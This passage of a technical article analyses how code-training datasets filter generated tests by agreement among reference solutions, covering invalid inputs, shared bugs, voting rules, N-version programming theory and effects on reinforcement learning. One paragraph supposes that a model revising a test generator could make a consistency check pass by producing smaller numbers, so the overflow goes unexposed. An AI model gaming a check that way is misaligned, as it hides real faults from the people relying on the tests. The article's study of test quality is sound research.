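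If a reference solution exceeds a limit or the outputs differ, the system sends the error message back to the model, which revises the generator. The first two rounds of revision produced enough tests for about 80% of problems. The third added little, so the researchers ran no more. The finished dataset has 27,965 problems, with an average of 86 tests each.

Reference solutions can disagree on a valid input when a problem has several correct answers, rounding errors or a flexible output format. The researchers cite these cases to argue that agreement between references is better than a validator. But a validator would be right to accept these inputs, because the fault is in how the outputs are compared. Discarding them prevents unfair tests but loses valid inputs, and it doesn't show how well two references detect invalid ones.

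Detecting invalid inputs matters especially here because the description of corner cases explicitly includes them. If the corner-case generator follows this description for the running problem, it may well produce unsorted lists. If both references are hash-set solutions like B, they will agree on all of these lists, which will then enter the suite as tests.

The feedback loop may add another bias. Suppose the generator produces lists with elements near 2,000,000,000, and references A and B disagree because A's 32-bit sum overflows. The model's only feedback is that the generator failed the consistency check. It could easily make the check pass by revising the generator to produce smaller numbers. No input would then expose the overflow, and the loop would have removed a whole region of the input domain rather than a single input. Fu and colleagues don't report whether this happens, but the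 error message wouldn't indicate that the original inputs were valid.

On CodeContests, the share of correct tests was reportedly lower with C and C++ solutions than with Python ones. Two possible reasons are integer overflow, which Python avoids, and the stray values that C and C++ programs can read from memory.

### Removing tests, solutions or whole problems

Chambon and colleagues start with a looser rule and tighten it later. A language model writes an input generator, which produces a batch of 15 inputs. Up to ten verified human solutions run on the whole batch, and the system keeps the batch if at least two of them print the same 15 outputs. This is a quorum rule, which requires a fixed number of solutions to agree, no matter how many others disagree.

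The model writes ten generators per problem. In the round meant to test correctness, 73.0% of the generators passed the rule, and 90.3% of problems received at least one batch. In a later round, which used large inputs to measure speed, the figures were 76.8% and 93.2%. The researchers warn against concluding that large inputs are easier to generate, because they had removed many difficult problems before the later round.

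Two matching solutions out of ten are weak evidence, so the researchers then run the correctness tests on all the solutions they have verified and filter at three levels:

- **Tests.** They remove a generated test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or print a wrong output. Caps limit the removals to 25% of a problem's generated tests for timeouts, and to 30% of the remainder for crashes and wrong outputs.
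- **Solutions.** A solution labelled correct must pass all the remaining tests, or they remove it from the pool of references. A solution labelled incorrect must still fail at least one test, or they remove it too.
- **Problems.** They remove the whole problem if it has fewer than five correct solutions left, if it has lost more than 25% of them, or if 5% or more of its incorrect solutions pass.

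The filter therefore removes either the test or the solutions that fail it, depending on how many fail. Suppose a version of the running problem has 100 verified solutions, and one invalid test, an unsorted list, makes only the two-pointer solutions print a wrong answer. If 50 solutions use two pointers, more than 40% fail, so the filter removes the test and keeps everything else. If 30 do, the filter keeps the test and removes those 30 solutions, then removes the problem because it has lost more than 25% of its solutions. If only 20 do, the filter keeps both the invalid test and the problem, and removes 20 correct programs from the pool. In this example, the filter works worst when only a few programs depend on the broken constraint.

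The same thresholds have the opposite effect when a valid test exposes a real bug. If 20 solutions have the bug, the filter correctly removes them, but if 50 have it, the filter removes the test and the faulty solutions can stay.

The researchers set the thresholds after inspecting individual problems by hand. The table shows seven of the eight cases they describe. In each case, all the correct solutions had passed before the generated tests were added.

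| What the researchers found | Correct solutions that still passed | Incorrect solutions that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in three solutions labelled correct | 98.3% | 32.9%, then 0% |
| Real bugs in solutions labelled correct | 92.7% | 0%, then 0% |
| A hard problem whose original tests missed many details | 80.5% | 20.3%, then 3.0% |
| Subtle constraint violations, with some ambiguous inputs | 48.2% | 6.7%, then 0.1% |
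| An input that broke a constraint | 48.0% | 27.6%, then 0% |
| Tests that rejected most correct solutions even after filtering | 18.2% | 2.0%, then 0% |
| Inputs too slow for many correct solutions | 11.8% | 5.3%, then 0% |

In these cases, real bugs affected few of the solutions labelled correct, while invalid inputs affected about half and slow inputs affected most. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate different outcomes, so they don't show how often each cause occurs. The last column also shows that rejecting more incorrect programs is no evidence that a test is valid. The input that broke a constraint helped eliminate every incorrect solution, but it also made more than half of the correct ones fail.

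In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received generated correctness tests. Before any filtering, these tests lowered the average pass rate of correct solutions from 99.99% to 89.98%. The rate fell on 134 of the 257 problems, by more than 50 percentage points on 20 of them. It rose on two, because some solutions that had timed out on the first run finished on the second. Over the full dataset, this stage reduced the number of problems from 3,928 to 3,061 and kept 85% of the correct solutions.

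The researchers allow up to 90% of the correct solutions to time out on a speed test before removing it. A large input that only some correct programs finish in time helps rank programs by speed, so the researchers don't treat this disagreement as a fault.

### What each voting rule discards

The unanimity, majority and quorum rules differ in how much disagreement they allow. The table shows how each rule applies to ten reference solutions that all finish on an input, with the quorum set to two.

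| How the ten outputs divide | Unanimity | Majority | Quorum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten match | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Nine match, one differs | Discards | Keeps | Keeps |
| Five print YES, five print NO | Discards | Discards | Keeps, though either output could be stored |
| Two match, the other eight all differ | Discards | Discards | Keeps |
| All ten differ | Discards | Discards | Discards |

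Of the three rules, unanimity discards the most inputs, both valid and invalid. It is the only one that discards an input when a single reference disagrees, which helps when only that reference depends on the constraint the input breaks. But if one reference is faulty, the rule can also discard every valid input that exposes the fault.

The number of references matters as much as the rule. Let q be the share of available solutions that depart from the usual output on an input, and suppose that someone picks k references independently. Ignoring the rare case in which every reference departs in the same way, the unanimity rule keeps the input with probability

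$$(1-q)^k.$$

An invalid input that affects one solution in ten passes a check with two references 81% of the time, but passes a check with 30 references only 4% of the time. A valid input that exposes a bug in one solution in a hundred passes 98% of the time with two references and 74% of the time with 30. Going from two references to 30 therefore catches most invalid inputs of the first kind, but also discards about a quarter of the valid inputs of the second kind. The gain is smaller if the references resemble one another, because extra references then add little new evidence.

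With 30 references, the majority rule would almost always keep both of these inputs. It protects valid inputs from occasional bugs, but it rarely rejects inputs that violate a constraint only a minority of solutions depend on. It works best when faulty programs fail in different ways and so disagree. Li and colleagues used a similar idea to choose among programs written by their model. They grouped the programs by their outputs on generated inputs and found that picking from the largest groups first worked best. They suggest that correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. On a problem whose only answers are YES and NO, however, each input has only one wrong answer, so all programs that answer it incorrectly agree.

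Li and colleagues did not need valid inputs for this grouping, and they note that even invalid ones can help separate programs that behave differently. In a test suite, however, the expected output must be correct because it decides whether a submission passes.

A quorum of two keeps nearly everything and suits a system that will filter again later. In Chambon and colleagues' second stage, if none of the verified solutions times out, at least 60% must give a correctness test's stored output. But up to 20% may time out, so a test can be kept when only about 40% give that output. The share can be even lower on problems with so many bad tests that the caps prevent the system from removing them all.

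### Why a checker has to come before the vote

None of these rules works if correct solutions may print different answers. Fu and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept several answers. In one version of the running problem, a program must print the positions of a pair that sums to t, or NONE if no pair does. On [1, 2, 3, 4] with t = 5, programs A and C print 1 and 4, while B prints 2 and 3.

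If the filter compares outputs literally, the unanimity rule discards this list and most others with several matching pairs, but keeps lists with one pair or none. The remaining tests would cover only the simplest inputs, and a program that failed whenever there were two pairs could pass them all. The majority rule keeps the list but stores 1 and 4, so the test rejects B and every other program that prints 2 and 3. Adding more references doesn't help, because the references are already correct.

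A checker solves this by judging each output separately. In this example, it would read the two positions, confirm that they are different and within the list, and add the elements. Both answers pass, so the filter can treat the references as agreeing and keep the input. The final suite has to use the same checker on new submissions, or it will reject correct ones.

The checker also has to compare outputs that contradict each other. On [3, 1, 2] with t = 3, B and C print positions 2 and 3, whose elements sum to 3, while A prints NONE. A's output has no positions to verify, so the checker has to treat NONE as wrong once another reference has found a pair. The filter then correctly flags the list, because the references disagree about whether an answer exists, not just about which answer to print.

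A checker also has to allow for differences in rounding and formatting. It might accept any decimal within one millionth of the expected value, or ignore letter case. If it is too strict, correct programs will appear to disagree, and if it is too lenient, it will miss real disagreements.

Writing a good checker for every problem is difficult. Chambon and colleagues avoid this by removing ambiguous problems, which excludes a whole class of problems. Fu and colleagues had a language model write the checkers and then had a model review and repair them. They tested this on 700 problems that needed a checker, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first step produced 334 valid checkers, and review and repair raised the number to 426, leaving 274 problems (39%) without a valid one.

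## Invalid inputs on which the reference solutions agree

The three references disagree about the unsorted list [3, 1, 2] when t = 3, but agree when t = 4. Program A adds 3 and 2, finds the sum too large, moves its right pointer to the 1 and gets 4. Program B reaches the 1 after passing the 3, and the two add to 4. Program C takes the 3 and finds a 1 in [1, 2]. All three print YES, so the unanimity rule keeps the input and stores YES as its expected output, even though the unsorted list makes the input invalid.

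For this list, the three programs disagree only when t = 3. When t = 5, they all find 3 + 2 and print YES. For any other target, they all print NO, because no two elements sum to t and each program prints YES only if it finds such a pair.

### Why programs agree on invalid inputs

Contest solutions rarely check constraints, so most run as usual when an input breaks one. Often the broken constraint doesn't affect the answer. An element of 2,000,000,001 is one above the limit, but it still fits in a 32-bit integer, and A, B and C process it like any other number.

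Breaking a constraint that an algorithm relies on may affect only some answers. On an unsorted list, A and C can miss a pair, but they never report a false one. Suppose a generator picks 1,000 random integers between 0 and 2,000,000,000, leaves them unsorted, and picks a random target between 0 and 4,000,000,000. The list has 499,500 pairs, so the chance that any of them sums to the target is at most about 1 in 8,000. The answer is NO on nearly every list, and all three programs print it. The generator breaks the sorting constraint on almost every run, yet nearly all of its inputs pass the filter, and they would still pass if more references like these were added.

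Reference solutions also agree because they use the same formula, even on inputs where it no longer makes sense. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a problem about trees. The input lists a tree's edges without their lengths and gives, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program has to find the lengths. The problem statement guarantees that some whole-number lengths of at least 1 produce these sums.

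The invalid test is a chain of eight vertices with the sums 32, 28, 22, 16, 16, 22, 28 and 32. Let w be the length of the first edge. Moving from vertex 1 to vertex 2 brings seven vertices closer by w and puts one farther by w, so the sum should fall by 6w. It falls by 4, so w would have to be 2/3. The reference solution rounded this down and printed 0, a length that the statement forbids.

Any other reference that used this formula and rounded down would print the same answer. On valid inputs the division leaves no remainder, so the rounding method doesn't matter. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number is just as correct, but it prints 1 on this input and fails the test. Zhang and colleagues report that this test did reject correct answers from a language model. Their validator accepted the input because it checked that the edges formed a tree and that each sum was within range,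 but not that suitable lengths existed.

### How many invalid inputs pass

The main measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests. Of these, 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. Li and colleagues had kept each test only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output, so the solutions had agreed on roughly 390,000 apparently invalid inputs.

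That count depends on the accuracy of the validators, which a language model wrote, and some of them were wrong. *CodeHacker* describes one that rejected the value 0 where the problem statement allowed it, and another that accepted up to about two million friendships in a problem that caps them at 100,000. Overly strict validators make the dataset look worse than it is, and overly lenient ones make it look better. The sample validator that Wang and colleagues print also checks every space and line break, so some of the rejected inputs may differ from valid ones only in layout.

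The 67.1% describes the tests that remained after filtering. How many invalid inputs the filter caught depends on how many there were to begin with. Let v be the share of inputs that were valid before filtering, and s the share of invalid inputs that passed. If the filter discarded no valid inputs, the valid share of the remaining tests is

$$\frac{v}{v+(1-v)s}.$$

Setting this equal to 67.1% gives s for any starting share:

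| Valid inputs before filtering | Invalid inputs that passed | Invalid inputs that the filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 21% | 79% |
| 50% | 49% | 51% |

Random mutation easily breaks complicated formats, so a low starting share of valid inputs is plausible. The agreement rule may therefore have caught the great majority of invalid inputs and still left a dataset in which one test in three was invalid.

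*CodeHacker* repeated the measurement with corrected validators on 2,000 problems drawn at random from CodeContests+. Half of the problems have a single correct output for each input, and half need a special checker. The comparison also covered HardTests (the dataset from *HARDTESTGEN*) and TACO (another large collection of programming problems).

| Dataset | Source of the test inputs | Inputs that passed the corrected validators |
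|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Random mutation, then agreement among 30 solutions | 71.41% |
| TACO | A language model's direct output | 81.84% |
| HardTests | Model-written generators and validators | 97.32% |
| CodeContests+ | Model-written generators and validators | 99.66% |

The two figures for CodeContests come from different problems and different validators, but both are about 30% invalid. The two datasets with validators had a much smaller share of invalid inputs. Their generators also came from a model that had read the constraints, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the validators. TACO's inputs came from such a model too, and they were valid more often than the mutated inputs that CodeContests kept after filtering.

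These pass rates may still be too high, because a corrected validator can miss a constraint that the original also missed. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write new tests for about 3,300 CodeContests+ problems, roughly 200 per problem, and their validators rejected about 30%. The researchers then inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% of those were also invalid. The tests were meant to break specific faulty programs, so they were probably near the edges of the input domain more often than tests from an ordinary generator would be.

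They also observed no failed runs of the reference solution. If that includes runs on the rejected inputs, a filter based only on crashes and timeouts would have caught none of those inputs. They appear to have used one reference per problem, so we can't tell from their result how many of the rejected inputs would have made reference solutions disagree.

### When an invalid input does harm

An invalid test is harmless to correct programs if every correct program submitted prints the stored output. The element of 2,000,000,001 is probably harmless, since only an unusually designed program would fail on it. A list of 200,001 integers is riskier because, although most programs would process it normally, a C++ program that reserves space for exactly 200,000 could overwrite other data.

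The input [3, 1, 2] with t = 4 can make a correct program fail. Suppose program D works like C but also stops and prints NO as soon as twice the current element exceeds t. This shortcut is correct on a sorted list because every later element is at least as large, so no remaining pair can sum to t. On [3, 1, 2], D stops at the 3 because 6 exceeds 4, and prints NO. The stored output is YES, so D fails.

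Running A, B and C could not have exposed this, because none of them has the shortcut. Agreement among references shows how those programs handle an invalid input, but the harm it causes depends on programs that the dataset builder may never have seen.

Submissions to such problems increasingly come from language models in training, which may use shortcuts that are rare among human solutions. If they do, a reference pool drawn from old contest submissions would underestimate how often invalid tests reject correct programs, because the references become less useful for predicting these rejections as the programs become more unusual.

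### Problems that reject almost every correct program

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on verdicts with 1.72 million submissions that CodeContests labels correct or incorrect. They took up to 100 of each kind per problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each. On more than 4,000 of these problems, CodeContests' tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, but this is weak evidence that the tests are good, because they rejected nearly all submissions.

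The researchers attribute the failures mainly to invalid tests, which made programs crash or print meaningless outputs, and to the lack of checkers in CodeContests for problems with several correct answers. They don't say how many problems each cause affected. If about a quarter of the problems accept several answers, as on Codeforces, missing checkers could explain failures on at most about 2,500 of the 10,166 problems. Invalid tests or some other fault would then account for at least about 1,500 failures.

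*CodeHacker* gives further evidence that invalid tests matter. After its corrected validators had removed invalid inputs, 98.96% of correct programs passed CodeContests' remaining tests on problems with a single answer. On problems that need a special checker, only 84.73% passed, even with corrected checkers, so those problems seem to have some additional fault. *CodeHacker* also differs from the other experiment in that it used only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' official compiler settings, which may have prevented some unrelated failures.

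It is surprising that so many correct programs fail tests filtered by a unanimity rule. If the same 30 solutions, chosen at random from the correct submissions, had passed every generated test of a problem, it would be almost impossible for only one in ten of all the correct submissions to pass those tests. Something must have differed between the filtering and the later evaluation.

Different solutions may have checked different inputs. Because a submission has to pass every test, invalid tests that each reject a few correct programs can then reject many together. CodeContests averages 101 generated tests per problem, of which about 33 are invalid by the validators' count. If each of these 33 independently rejected 7% of correct programs, only about 9% of correct programs would pass them all. With 30 reference solutions, a single such test would still go undetected about 11% of the time.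 The combined loss would probably be smaller in practice, since a program that fails one invalid test is likely to fail others that break the same constraint.

The losses may have come partly from algorithms that none of the 30 solutions used and from the contest-site tests that the agreement rule did not cover. C++ programs may also have read different stray values from memory on the evaluation machine.

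Replacing the tests in CodeContests nearly doubled the number of problems on which the true positive and true negative rates both reached 90%. The new dataset, CodeContests+, averaged 98 tests per problem, but a version with only 25 tests per problem still had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests. CodeContests+ has checkers as well as validators, so this gain also reflects the effect of both.

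### Effects on training

Wang and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once with each dataset, and tested both versions on LiveCodeBench. The version trained on CodeContests+ had a higher share of passing solutions at every level of difficulty, with 96.5% against 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% against 78.6% on medium ones and 34.0% against 32.9% on hard ones.

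This gain can't be attributed to valid inputs alone. For training, the researchers used only the CodeContests+ problems with true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%. This selection removed problems with weak tests, faulty checkers or invalid inputs. They write that they compared the datasets on identical sets of problems, but they describe the other training set simply as the original CodeContests, so it is unclear whether they applied the same selection to both. Even with the same problems, the two datasets would differ in their checkers and in how thoroughly their tests cover the input domain.

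Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of validity by training the same model on their new tests with and without the validator. They also compared the all-or-nothing reward with one that adds partial credit equal to a tenth of the share of tests passed. The table gives the LiveCodeBench scores.

| Training tests | All-or-nothing reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| New tests, with validator | 67.84 | 68.39 |
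| New tests, without validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 |

Without the validator, the score fell by 1.82 points under the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.18 points with partial credit. This difference would be expected if invalid tests were rejecting correct programs, because a correct program that fails one bad test gets no reward under the all-or-nothing scheme but still gets some with partial credit. Even without a validator, the new tests gave better results than CodeContests+, whose inputs are mostly valid. The researchers had designed the new tests to expose a wide range of faulty programs, which seems to have mattered more than removing every invalid input.

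Another of their comparisons suggests the same thing. Tests that a language model wrote directly and then revised using a reference solution produced a score of 65.75, slightly above the 65.41 for CodeContests+.

All these differences are small. Chambon and colleagues, who also used LiveCodeBench, estimated how much scores vary on a test set of about 300 problems and concluded that even a 4% fall in their results was less significant than it looked. The comparison with and without a validator is therefore modest evidence that invalid tests harm training, and only weak evidence of how much they harm it.

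### Wrong programs rejected for the wrong reason

Invalid tests can also make a suite look better at catching wrong programs. Suppose a faulty program for the running problem compares only neighbouring elements. On the invalid input [3, 1, 2] with t = 5, the references all print YES because 3 and 2 sum to 5. The faulty program tries 3 + 1 and 1 + 2, prints NO and fails. Program D, which is correct, also prints NO and fails, because twice 3 exceeds 5.

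Removing this test may let the faulty program pass, which would lower the suite's true negative rate. *CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect and measured it on the 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need special checkers. Removing the inputs that the corrected validators rejected lowered the true negative rate from 82.18% to 82.08%, while the true positive rate rose from 95.34% to 95.50%.

The fall of 0.10 percentage points means that about one wrong program in a thousand failed only because of invalid inputs. This change is tiny, but CodeContests+ had few invalid inputs to remove, since 99.66% of its inputs across the full 2,000 problems were already valid. The result therefore gives little idea of how far the rate would fall in a dataset like CodeContests, where nearly 29% of inputs were invalid. The effect on a single problem can be much larger, as with the constraint-breaking input that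 Chambon and colleagues found.

Adding valid tests that catch the same faults can make up for a lower true negative rate. Here, the sorted list [1, 2, 3] with t = 4 is such a test. The faulty program tries 1 + 2 and 2 + 3 and wrongly prints NO, while program D finds 1 + 3 and passes. *CodeHacker* did the same on a larger scale by adding valid inputs aimed at particular faulty submissions. Together with corrected checkers, these inputs raised the true negative rate to 96.05%.

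## Valid inputs discarded because reference solutions share a bug

A valid input that exposes a mistake in new submissions can expose the same mistake in the reference solutions. Whether the filter then keeps the input depends on how many references contain the mistake and how they fail.

In the earlier example, the list [2000000000, 2000000000] with t = 4,000,000,000 is valid, and only program A adds in 32 bits. Suppose program C also adds in 32 bits because, instead of searching for t minus the current element, it adds the current element to each one it checks and compares the sum with t. A and C then both overflow and print NO, while B correctly prints YES.

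Because A and C share the bug, the majority rule keeps the list and stores NO as the expected output. The resulting test rejects B and every other correct program, and it accepts any submission that overflows in the same way. Discarding the input would be less harmful here, although the majority rule correctly kept it when only A had the bug.

| How the references fail on a valid input | Unanimity rule | Majority rule |
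|---|---|---|
| Only A overflows: one NO, two YES | Discards it | Keeps it with the correct output |
| A and C overflow: two NO, one YES | Discards it | Keeps it with a wrong output |
| Every reference crashes | Discards it | Discards it |
| Every reference prints the same wrong output | Keeps it with a wrong output | Keeps it with a wrong output |

The list [5] is an example of the shared crash, since all three programs tried to read a missing second element. A shared wrong output is harder to notice because the programs neither crash nor disagree. If A and C were the only two references, as in a pipeline like Fu and colleagues', they would agree on NO and the filter would record no sign of the overflow. A validator would not help either, because it would correctly accept the list and does not check the stored output.

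### How often accepted programs are wrong

In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems. On 43.4% of the problems, at least one accepted solution was wrong. They found 3,440 bugs, about one for every 157 solutions.

The official tests missed the real bugs in the wrong solutions, although the tests looked thorough by the usual measures. They ran every line of code in 88.2% of these solutions and took every branch in 78.9%. For 32.5%, they achieved a perfect mutation score, which means they detected every small artificial bug inserted into the program.

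The same group later released the faulty programs as a dataset, *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024). They started from accepted submissions to AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and excluded 48 problems that allow several correct outputs. For each of the remaining 891 problems, they wrote a random input generator by hand and produced 100 valid inputs. They ran all the accepted programs on each input, took the most common output as correct, and counted every program that printed something else as faulty.

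This gave 3,043 faulty programs across 324 problems, which had an average of 28.2 official tests each. The total is lower than in the first study partly because the researchers removed some C++ programs whose odd behaviour came from uninitialised variables.

More than 95% of the accepted programs printed the same output on 89.7% of the bug-exposing inputs for C++, 83.1% for Java and 80.0% for Python. On the remaining inputs, at least 5% of the programs printed something different. If a dataset builder drew 30 references at random from the accepted programs, the unanimity rule would discard each of these remaining inputs with a probability of at least 79%. With two references, the probability would be at least 10%.

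These counts probably understate the problem, because inputs drawn uniformly at random rarely reach the edges of the domain. In the running problem, if n is uniform between 1 and 200,000, the chance that at least one of 100 inputs has n = 1 is about 1 in 2,000. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* targeted edge cases and found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 accepted ones (2.9%), although on a different selection of problems.

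The method also cannot detect a bug that nearly every program shares, because the few correct programs would then look faulty. Liu and colleagues checked by hand every test on which the most common output had less than 95% of the vote. That would probably catch a wrong answer with a narrow majority, but a nearly unanimous wrong answer would pass.

*TrickyBugs* includes up to five reference programs per problem and recommends using them to check new inputs. If all the references agree, the input is "likely valid", and otherwise it is "highly probable to be invalid". But when the researchers built the dataset, they treated disagreement as proof of a bug, because they had already made sure that the inputs were valid. The references always printed the majority output on the 100 random inputs, so they are less likely to contain bugs than ordinary accepted programs. They may still contain bugs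 that those inputs didn't expose, and one of these bugs may cause a disagreement on a new edge case.

Reference solutions that share a shortcut can pass a few tests and still agree on a wrong answer. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) describes a task of checking whether three numbers between 1 and 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. One program checks only whether they sum to 17. It passes the existing tests but wrongly prints YES for 5, 4 and 8. Three references with this shortcut would agree on the wrong answer for 72 of the 1,000 valid inputs.

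Programs written by language models have the same weakness. The same paper looked at EvalPlus, a benchmark of 164 short coding tasks with a basic and an extended set of tests. For 151 of the tasks, it found model-written programs that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. The programs came from many attempts, so 151 out of 164 isn't a failure rate, but a builder who picks reference solutions by running them on a weak test suite could easily pick one of these.

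### Independent programmers, coinciding failures

Several reference solutions protect against bugs only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Safety engineers relied on the same idea when they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority output. If the failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on one in 100 million.

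Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. For a simplified missile-defence problem, 27 students at two American universities separately wrote programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own carefully tested program.

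Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For instance, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. The experiment used one task and student programmers, so the tenfold excess won't carry over to other problems. But the students were in a similar situation to contest entrants, who also work separately from a single statement and have often learned the same algorithms.

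### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on input $x$. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with probability $E[\theta]$. On a particular input, two independently chosen versions both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average of this over all inputs is

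$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the others. A single version then fails on 1% of inputs. If versions failed independently, two of them would both fail on an input with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, which is 50 times as high. When one version fails on an input, another has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

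The table shows how the unanimity rule affects the hard 2% of inputs in the model. It assumes that all failing programs print the same wrong output, as they must when the only answers are YES and NO.

| References | Kept with the correct output | Kept with a wrong output | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

With three references, the rule discards three quarters of the valid inputs that could expose the bug, and half of those it keeps have the wrong expected output. This loss would look harmless in a summary of the dataset, because the rule discards only 1.5% of all valid inputs. Adding references removes the wrong outputs, but also nearly all the inputs that could expose the bug.

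Under the majority rule, adding references makes a wrong verdict less likely when $\theta(x)$ is below one half and more likely when it is above. If 30% of accepted programs fail on an input, the majority is wrong 22% of the time with three references and 10% of the time with nine. If 60% fail, it is wrong 65% of the time with three and 73% with nine.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that teams deliberately develop in different ways. Each method of development has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate for one version of each kind is

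$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose Java solutions fail half the time on the 2% of inputs whose sums overflow, and Python solutions fail half the time on a different 2%, where long lists exceed the time limit. A Java and a Python solution then never fail on the same input, so a mixed pair can't agree on a wrong answer. But the unanimity rule discards 2% of valid inputs with the mixed pair, compared with 1% for two Java references, because the mixed pair loses inputs from both groups. Mixing languages or algorithms therefore helps prevent wrong expected outputs but discards more valid inputs.

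Writing reference solutions in different languages also doesn't stop them from sharing a bug when many people misread the same sentence in the problem statement. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* rechecked its findings by having a language model write a new solver for each problem without seeing the expected outputs. On one AtCoder problem, the solver misread the statement in the same way as the faulty submissions. The researchers discovered this only because a brute-force calculation, done in two ways, contradicted the solver.

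### The inputs most at risk

The losses fall on inputs where $\theta(x)$ is high, and several kinds recur across problems:

- **Overflow.** C++ and Java programmers commonly use 32-bit integers by default, so a sum just above 2,147,483,647 can defeat many solutions at once.
- **Boundary values.** As with the list [5], a program may fail only at the edge of the allowed range. In an accepted AtCoder submission that the audit describes, a table had room for n entries, and the program wrote one entry too many when another input, k, reached its maximum of n − 1. It crashed on an input as small as n = 3.
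- **Deep recursion.** The longest valid lists can overflow the stack of every recursive reference at once.
- **Maximum sizes.** The largest lists can push several slow references past the time limit together.

The audit's test system removes the default stack limit so that deep recursion doesn't crash correct solutions on valid inputs. The stack stays capped on macOS, where these crashes still happen, so the researchers blocked their script from running there.

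A language model also sorted the audit's faulty submissions by type of bug. Off-by-one errors, integer overflows, array overruns and other boundary mistakes made up 40% of them, and another 16% missed a special case. These labels are rough, since a second model agreed with only 43.3% of a sample of 60. The agents that wrote the tests were also told to try extreme values and overflows, so they were more likely to find bugs of this kind.

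Valid inputs on which many programs fail are useful as tests, but those failures also make the filter likely to discard them. If new submissions resemble the $k$ references, an input $x$ catches a submission with probability $\theta(x)$, and the unanimity rule keeps the input with the right output with probability $(1-\theta(x))^k$. The product of the two is largest when $\theta(x) = 1/(k+1)$. With two references, the inputs most likely to both survive and catch a submission are therefore those that about a third of programs fail. With 30, they are those that about 3% fail, and an input that a third fail has almost no chance of surviving. Real submissions are usually worse than accepted references, so the surviving inputs are more useful than this suggests, but an input on which most references fail is still lost.

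### Shared errors in recent reference pools

The audit took its expected outputs from eight accepted human solutions per problem, after removing near copies. On one AtCoder problem, 123 accepted submissions looked faulty because their outputs differed from the one these references supported. The researchers then ran 200 accepted submissions on the same inputs, and the majority agreed with the 123. They concluded that the eight references were the outliers and withdrew all 123 findings.

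A vote of 200 programs against eight doesn't prove which side is right, but it shows that eight distinct solutions can be unrepresentative. Using eight references instead of three had added little protection. Three would have confirmed every surviving finding that eight did, and eight were still not enough on this problem.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* also compares human and model-written solutions on 41 Codeforces problems. Three accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs for 1,795 inputs, and a panel of model-written solutions that had passed the sample tests voted on the output for each input. On 15 inputs, the panel gave more votes to a different output. The paper attributes all 15 to model solutions that shared a wrong answer. Brute force confirmed the human output on 13. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, so the researchers decided those by argument.

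Fifteen in 1,795 is less than 1%, but the 15 inputs came from only two problems, 13 of them from one problem. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this uneven pattern. Passing the samples is much easier than passing a judge's full suite, so accepted model solutions would probably share fewer errors. Still, a builder who used only this panel and the majority rule could have stored wrong outputs for these inputs, believing that many separate solutions supported them.

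### Repairing the test when an accepted solution fails

Some pipelines, like Fu and colleagues' feedback loop, discard inputs and also teach the generator to avoid them. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires every solution labelled correct to print the expected output on every test. The labels come from the contest sites' verdicts, and the researchers first remove solutions that fail the public tests.

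For each problem, a language model revises an existing input generator and the commands that run it. One reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system then runs the tests on an average of 309 correct and 594 incorrect solutions per problem and reports the failures to the model. The model must mark a command for replacement if its input makes the reference solution fail, because the prompt classes such inputs as "invalid or unhelpful". It must also mark commands whose inputs make solutions labelled correct fail. The model can change the generator and remove or add commands, but its reply has no field for reporting that an accepted solution is wrong.

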